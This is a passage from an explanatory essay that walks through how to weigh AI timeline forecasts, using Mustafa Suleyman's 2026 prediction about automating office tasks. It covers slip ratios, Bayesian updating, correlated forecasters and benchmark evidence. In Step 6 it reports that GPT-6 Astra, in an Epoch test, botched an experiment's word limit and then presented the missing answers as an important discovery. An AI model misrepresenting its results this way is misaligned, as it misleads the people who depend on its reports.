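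The group no longer thinks it has continued. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

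Progress in 2025 was slower than the group had predicted, which is a good reason to add time to its next forecasts. The group did add time, but it has since moved its forecast earlier again. Its main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company. If the estimate is right, the pace of progress in 2025 would be a poor guide to 2027, because the speed-up had barely begun in 2025. But one company's research is a narrow basis for moving a date by more than a year, and people outside the company can't easily check the estimate.

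Outside forecasters are also less independent of one another than one might assume from their number. Alexander, who graded the researchers' surveys, co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project helped review the AI Digest survey. Outside forecasters have no AI model to sell, which removes one source of bias, but they read the same charts and talk to many of the same people. When several of them shorten their timelines in the same month, they may all be reacting to the same few results.

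## Weighing a new claim about AI timelines

People usually have to decide how to respond to a forecast before they can tell whether it was right. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a forecast in February 2026 that can be checked in 2027. This section uses it to show how to weigh such a claim in six steps.

Suleyman told the Financial Times that he expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He also said that most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people do at a computer "will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* gives the full wording. According to ARY News' *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026), the interview came out on a Wednesday, which was 11 February, so the deadline for his forecast falls between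 11 February and 11 August 2027.

### Step 1: split the statement

| Kind of claim | What Suleyman forecast | What would make it true by August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | AI does more than half of a fixed list of tasks as well as a competent professional |
| Adoption | Most computer tasks in white-collar work fully automated | Employers leave more than half of those tasks entirely to AI |
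| Workforce | No figure | – |

Most listeners would have taken "will be fully automated" to mean that offices would actually work this way. A defender could read it as "could be fully automated", which would make the second claim, like the first, about capability.

Many people also took Suleyman's forecast to be about jobs. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reported his remarks accurately, but its headline referred to "all white-collar work". In June Suleyman objected, "I said 'tasks'", according to CXM World's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*. *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Suleyman expected AI to help white-collar workers with tasks rather than replace their roles.

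He was right that he had given no number of jobs, but his remarks gave listeners reason to worry. TechSpot paraphrases him as saying in February that almost everyone who works at a computer could be at risk. His clarification also weakens the adoption claim, since a task that AI helps a person with is not fully automated, but the February wording is still the one to score.

### Step 2: find the matching record

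The four earlier waves contain only one scored capability claim, which came true on time. One claim is too few to rely on, so it helps to add forecasts about AI itself. Zuckerberg's forecast of an AI engineer has a slip ratio of 1 to 1.4. The ratio for *AI 2027* was 1.5 at first, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports newer data up to July 2026 that lower it to about 1.3.

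The record has three scored forecasts to compare with the adoption claim, and their median slip ratio is about 1.4. Amodei's forecast about code is a closer match because it also concerns how much of a profession's work AI will do. Its slip ratio is at least 3.5 for code in general.

The record of past workforce forecasts can't be used to correct Suleyman's date. Predicting what will happen to accountants' jobs requires a separate forecast with its own date.

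### Step 3: stretch the lead time

Slip ratios of 1.5 to 2 are a reasonable first guess for the adoption claim. Applying them to the claim's 12 to 18 months gives 18 to 36 months, or a due date between August 2027 and February 2029.

That range is too narrow. Eleven forecasts from the four waves have a slip ratio, and only Aurora's launch clearly falls between 1.5 and 2. Four came true with lower ratios, Tesla's Semi had a higher one, and the other five are still open or were abandoned. Leaving out the open and abandoned forecasts would remove every ratio above 2.4 and could make doubling the forecast time seem cautious.

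| Slip ratio | 12 months becomes | 18 months becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
| 1.5 | August 2027 | May 2028 |
| 2 | February 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3.5 | August 2029 | May 2031 |

The bottom row uses the ratio for Amodei's forecast, which is a minimum because it will keep rising until AI writes 90 percent of all code. A fair range for the adoption claim therefore runs from August 2027 to some time after May 2031. The capability claim needs a much smaller adjustment. With a ratio between 1 and 1.4, it would come true between February 2027 and March 2028.

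### Step 4: scale the amount separately

The magnitude ratio helps estimate how much of the forecast will have come true by the original date. Suleyman's "most" means at least 50 percent of computer tasks by August 2027. Outside trucking, the median magnitude ratio in the record is between 0.5 and 0.8, which would put the actual share at 25 to 40 percent. This is probably too generous, because some of those forecasts started from a high base. Measured on the increase alone, the ratio was 0.3 for Deloitte's forecast and 0.4 for the World Economic Forum's. If AI did 5 percent of these tasks unaided in February 2026, Suleyman was forecasting a rise of at least 45 percentage points, and 0.3 to 0.4 of that would bring the total to about 19 to 23 percent.

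Even a fifth may be too high. American workers were using generative AI for about 6 percent of their working hours in May 2026, and much of that use was for help with tasks that people still did themselves. The figure excludes work that AI agents do unattended.

Moving the deadline to 2029 and also cutting the amount expected in 2029 to a fifth would count the same delay twice.

### Step 5: ask how much the statement is worth

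Suppose a reader had given the capability claim a 20 percent chance before hearing Suleyman. How far his statement should raise that figure depends on how likely he would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

new belief = *p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *p* is the probability assigned to the claim before hearing the speaker make it, *a* is the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, and *b* is the chance that the speaker would make it if it were false. If *p* is 0.2, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.6, the updated probability is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 percent.

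If 20 of 100 such claims are true, and executives announce 18 of the true ones and 48 of the false ones, the public hears 66 announcements. Of these, 18, or 27 percent, are true.

The numbers are invented, but a high *b* seems right for Suleyman. His division sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. TechSpot reports that in the same interview he described a "professional-grade AGI" that Microsoft expects will win it a large share of the business market. Someone with that product to sell would probably sound hopeful whether or not the date was realistic.

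Other speakers deserve more weight, or less.

| Speaker | *a* | *b* | Belief rises from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would say it whether or not it was true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% (no change) |
| Sells the product | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Has private test results and speaks only when they are good | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Has rarely made a false claim of this kind | 0.9 | 0.2 | 53% |
| Loses money or standing by saying it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% |

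The last row could describe the head of a law firm who tells clients that software will soon do most of the work they pay the firm for. Few people in that position would say this even if they believed it, but even fewer would say it if they didn't believe it.

Suleyman's private evidence may add little to what outsiders can learn about AI capability. In December he said that Microsoft was deliberately two or three months behind the most advanced AI because of the cost (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). If so, outsiders can learn much of what he knows by testing rivals' public models. He also sees how customers use Copilot, but that matters more for the adoption claim.

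The reader's starting belief should not come from the record of executives' forecasts. Four of the 14 forecasts in the pooled record, or 29 percent, came true on time or did better. That rate covers only outcomes executives had already announced, so it is comparable with the reader's belief after Suleyman's statement, which is 27 percent. Starting from 29 percent and then raising it because of Suleyman's statement would count the announcement twice.

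By Bayes' rule, a leader who conspicuously declined to make the forecast would lower the reader's belief from 20 to about 6 percent, using the original numbers. A weakened forecast should therefore count as evidence too. At the December event, Suleyman forecast that AI would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital office tasks, "likely in '27, but certainly by '28". In ten months, his latest date had moved from August 2027 to the end of 2028, and "most, if not all" had become "many, if not most". The December forecast was stronger in one respect, because exceeding human performance is harder than matching it. Even so, anyone who raised their estimate in February had reason to lower it slightly in December.

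### Why five leaders are not five witnesses

Angelo cites Suleyman's forecast alongside warnings from Amodei, Musk and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, and mentions Altman's unease at seeing his own work become obsolete. If all five had made the same claim and judged it independently, each statement would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). Together they would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise the reader's belief in the claim from 20 to 65 percent.

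Now suppose that all five had formed their opinion from one chart of growing computing power. Once the first had spoken, the other four would add nothing, and the belief would stay at 27 percent. Real cases fall in between. A rough correction is:

effective number of witnesses = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of speakers and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent judgements to 1 for copies. Five speakers with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.7 independent speakers, and the belief rises to 33 percent.

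The five also made different claims. Suleyman was talking about tasks, Amodei about entry-level jobs, Farley about half of all American white-collar jobs, and Musk about AGI. Farley is probably the most independent of them because he buys AI and doesn't sell it, though he may have based his view on other people's forecasts.

Surveys can repeat one opinion on a much larger scale. TechIntelPro's *Survey* (2026) reports that the website ResumeTemplates asked 933 American business leaders in February 2026 whether they agreed with Suleyman's prediction, and 60 percent did. The survey report refers to white-collar jobs, which Suleyman's forecast did not mention. In *Why Executives May Be Overestimating The Speed Of AI’s White-Collar Takeover*, Tsipursky (2026) interviewed ResumeTemplates' own career strategist, who called the figure partly aspirational because senior leaders tend to turn sweeping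 predictions into business targets. The 60 percent figure shows how far Suleyman's forecast had spread but is weak evidence that it was right. The leaders' answers about their own companies are more useful. Only 24 percent said they were eliminating roles because AI could do the work.

Retractions can be correlated as well. Mousicos reports that Altman and Amodei softened their warnings about jobs in May 2026, a month before Suleyman did. Altman admitted he was wrong, saying he had expected more entry-level office jobs to have gone by then and that his "intuitions were just off". But stories about mass unemployment had also become awkward for companies trying to sell AI to employers, so three softer statements in two months are no more independent than three alarming ones would be.

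### Step 6: add the direct evidence

By December 2026 anyone could check how well AI did professional work, and those results deserve more weight than anything an executive said in February.

The fastest progress is on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Decoder reports that the best rate rose from 2.5 to 16.1 percent in the eight months to July 2026.

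Two simple projections of that trend reach 50 percent about a year apart. If the rate keeps gaining 1.7 percentage points a month, it reaches 50 percent around March 2028. If the odds of success keep growing by the same factor each month, it does so around February 2027, at the start of Suleyman's window. Two data points aren't enough to tell which projection is right. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also warn that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

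Epoch AI ran a less tidy test by giving AI models its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their word limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. But Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because AI had become good enough that staff now partly rely on it for that work.

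*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the newer models Epoch tested in November met the standard for an employee. Other results are more favourable. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scores 75.5 percent on banking, law and consulting tasks that take people several hours. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but added that such tasks are only one part of most jobs.

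The reader can apply the same rule to these results. Suppose the rise on the Remote Labor Index was four times as likely if the capability claim is on course as if it isn't. The reader's belief in the claim then rises from 27 to 60 percent. Suppose also that Epoch's November result was only a little over half as likely if the claim is on course as if it isn't. The belief then falls to about 45 percent. Another reader might choose different numbers, but the two results would probably still move the estimate more than Suleyman's statement did.

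The adoption claim looks far weaker. Only a quarter of American businesses were using AI for anything in late 2026. Nearly all the rest would have to start using it and then reorganise their offices within eight months for employers to hand over most computer tasks to AI by August 2027. Putting the chance of that above 5 percent seems hard to defend.

### How this compares with current forecasts

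| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Daron Acemoglu, cited by Suleyman in October 2026 | Jobs affected by AI | About 5% within ten years |

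The first two rows describe something much harder than matching an ordinary professional on most tasks. A forecaster must therefore consider Suleyman's capability claim at least as likely to come true by a given date as AI that beats every expert. Someone who accepted the AI Futures Project's figures would find a 45 percent chance by August 2027 unremarkable. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, could also accept that chance without contradicting his median of 2040, because automating everything takes far longer than matching humans at most desk work.

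*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains what changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused some 80 percent of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 percent. The update uses several methods to estimate when AI could replace the best human AI researchers, and the estimates range from February 2027 to mid-2028. However, several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement needs the same correction as the five leaders' agreement.

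These forecasts can also change quickly. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, and the large jump followed in November. A reader who relies on such a forecast should treat it as the forecaster's view on the day it was made and check for a newer one.

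Acemoglu's figure concerns jobs, so it can't be compared with a claim about tasks. Sina's *10年内仅5%* (2026) reports that Suleyman cited the figure on social media. Someone who thinks employers will adopt AI very slowly can expect it to match professionals at most tasks by 2027 and still affect few jobs by 2036. But that person can't also expect employers to fully automate most office tasks by August 2027.

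### The dispute over which past cases count

The procedure depends on the reference class chosen in Step 2, and people who accept every other step may still disagree about that choice. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects are best understood from how earlier technologies spread. That would make electric motors and office software suitable comparisons. He allows for an exception if AI's development changes abruptly, for instance because AI begins to improve itself.

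Kokotajlo thinks that exception will probably arrive in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), he and Erdil disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent. If Kokotajlo is right, past technologies are poor guides to what AI will be able to do.

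Narayanan replies that even then, no achievement in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. Employers would still have to decide what to hand over. Kokotajlo expects the resulting systems to learn quickly from all kinds of experience, which would remove much of what has slowed employers down. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, is between the two. He expects superintelligence by 2030, but calls it totally wrong to think that a model like GPT-6 can already automate white-collar work, because such a model lacks basic abilities to learn on the job.

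Readers can weigh Suleyman's claim without settling this dispute. AI's recent progress is the better comparison for his claim about capability, while earlier office technologies are the better comparison for his claim about adoption. The comparison for adoption would need to change if employers' use of AI began to rise several times faster than it did in 2026.

### Common misuses

**Reading "late" as "never"** is a mistake. Someone will be making it if offices still look much the same in August 2027 and they conclude that AI will never do office work. AT&T's operators, Aurora's trucks and the code at Anthropic all show that a technology can arrive after many people have stopped expecting it. It is better to replace the missed date with a later one and a probability. Anyone who means "never" should be able to name an obstacle that more time won't remove.

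**Using the workforce record against a capability claim.** It is a mistake to answer a forecast about what AI will be able to do with an employment statistic, such as the number of call-centre agents. The reverse mistake is to argue that accountants will soon be out of work because AI can prove famous theorems. Readers can avoid both by writing down exactly what the forecast is about and accepting only evidence that measures the same thing.

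**People can choose the class that gives the answer they want.** Suleyman's 18 months can end in August 2027 or after May 2031, depending on the comparison. A sceptic who picks trucks and an enthusiast who picks chess programs can both sound reasonable. A class is suspect if it is oddly narrow, or if the person names it only after hearing the result. The remedy is to choose the class before doing the arithmetic and to publish the answer alongside the answer from at least one rival class. If the two are far apart, the forecast should give a wide range.

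**Ignoring the cost of being unprepared.** A reader may decide that a claim has a 27 percent chance of being true and then act as if it had none. Suppose an accounting student could take a $500 course that would save her $5,000 if the claim came true. The course is worth taking if that chance is above 10 percent. She is also considering leaving her degree, which would gain her $60,000 if the claim is true and lose her $100,000 if it is false. Leaving makes sense only if the chance is above 62.5 percent (100 ÷ 160). At 27 percent, she should take the course and stay at university, though a third of the leaders in the ResumeTemplates survey would have told high school students to avoid a four-year degree.

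The same reasoning applies to governments. Erdil put the probability of the same event at roughly 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent, but Patel found that they agreed society needs a serious plan for it.
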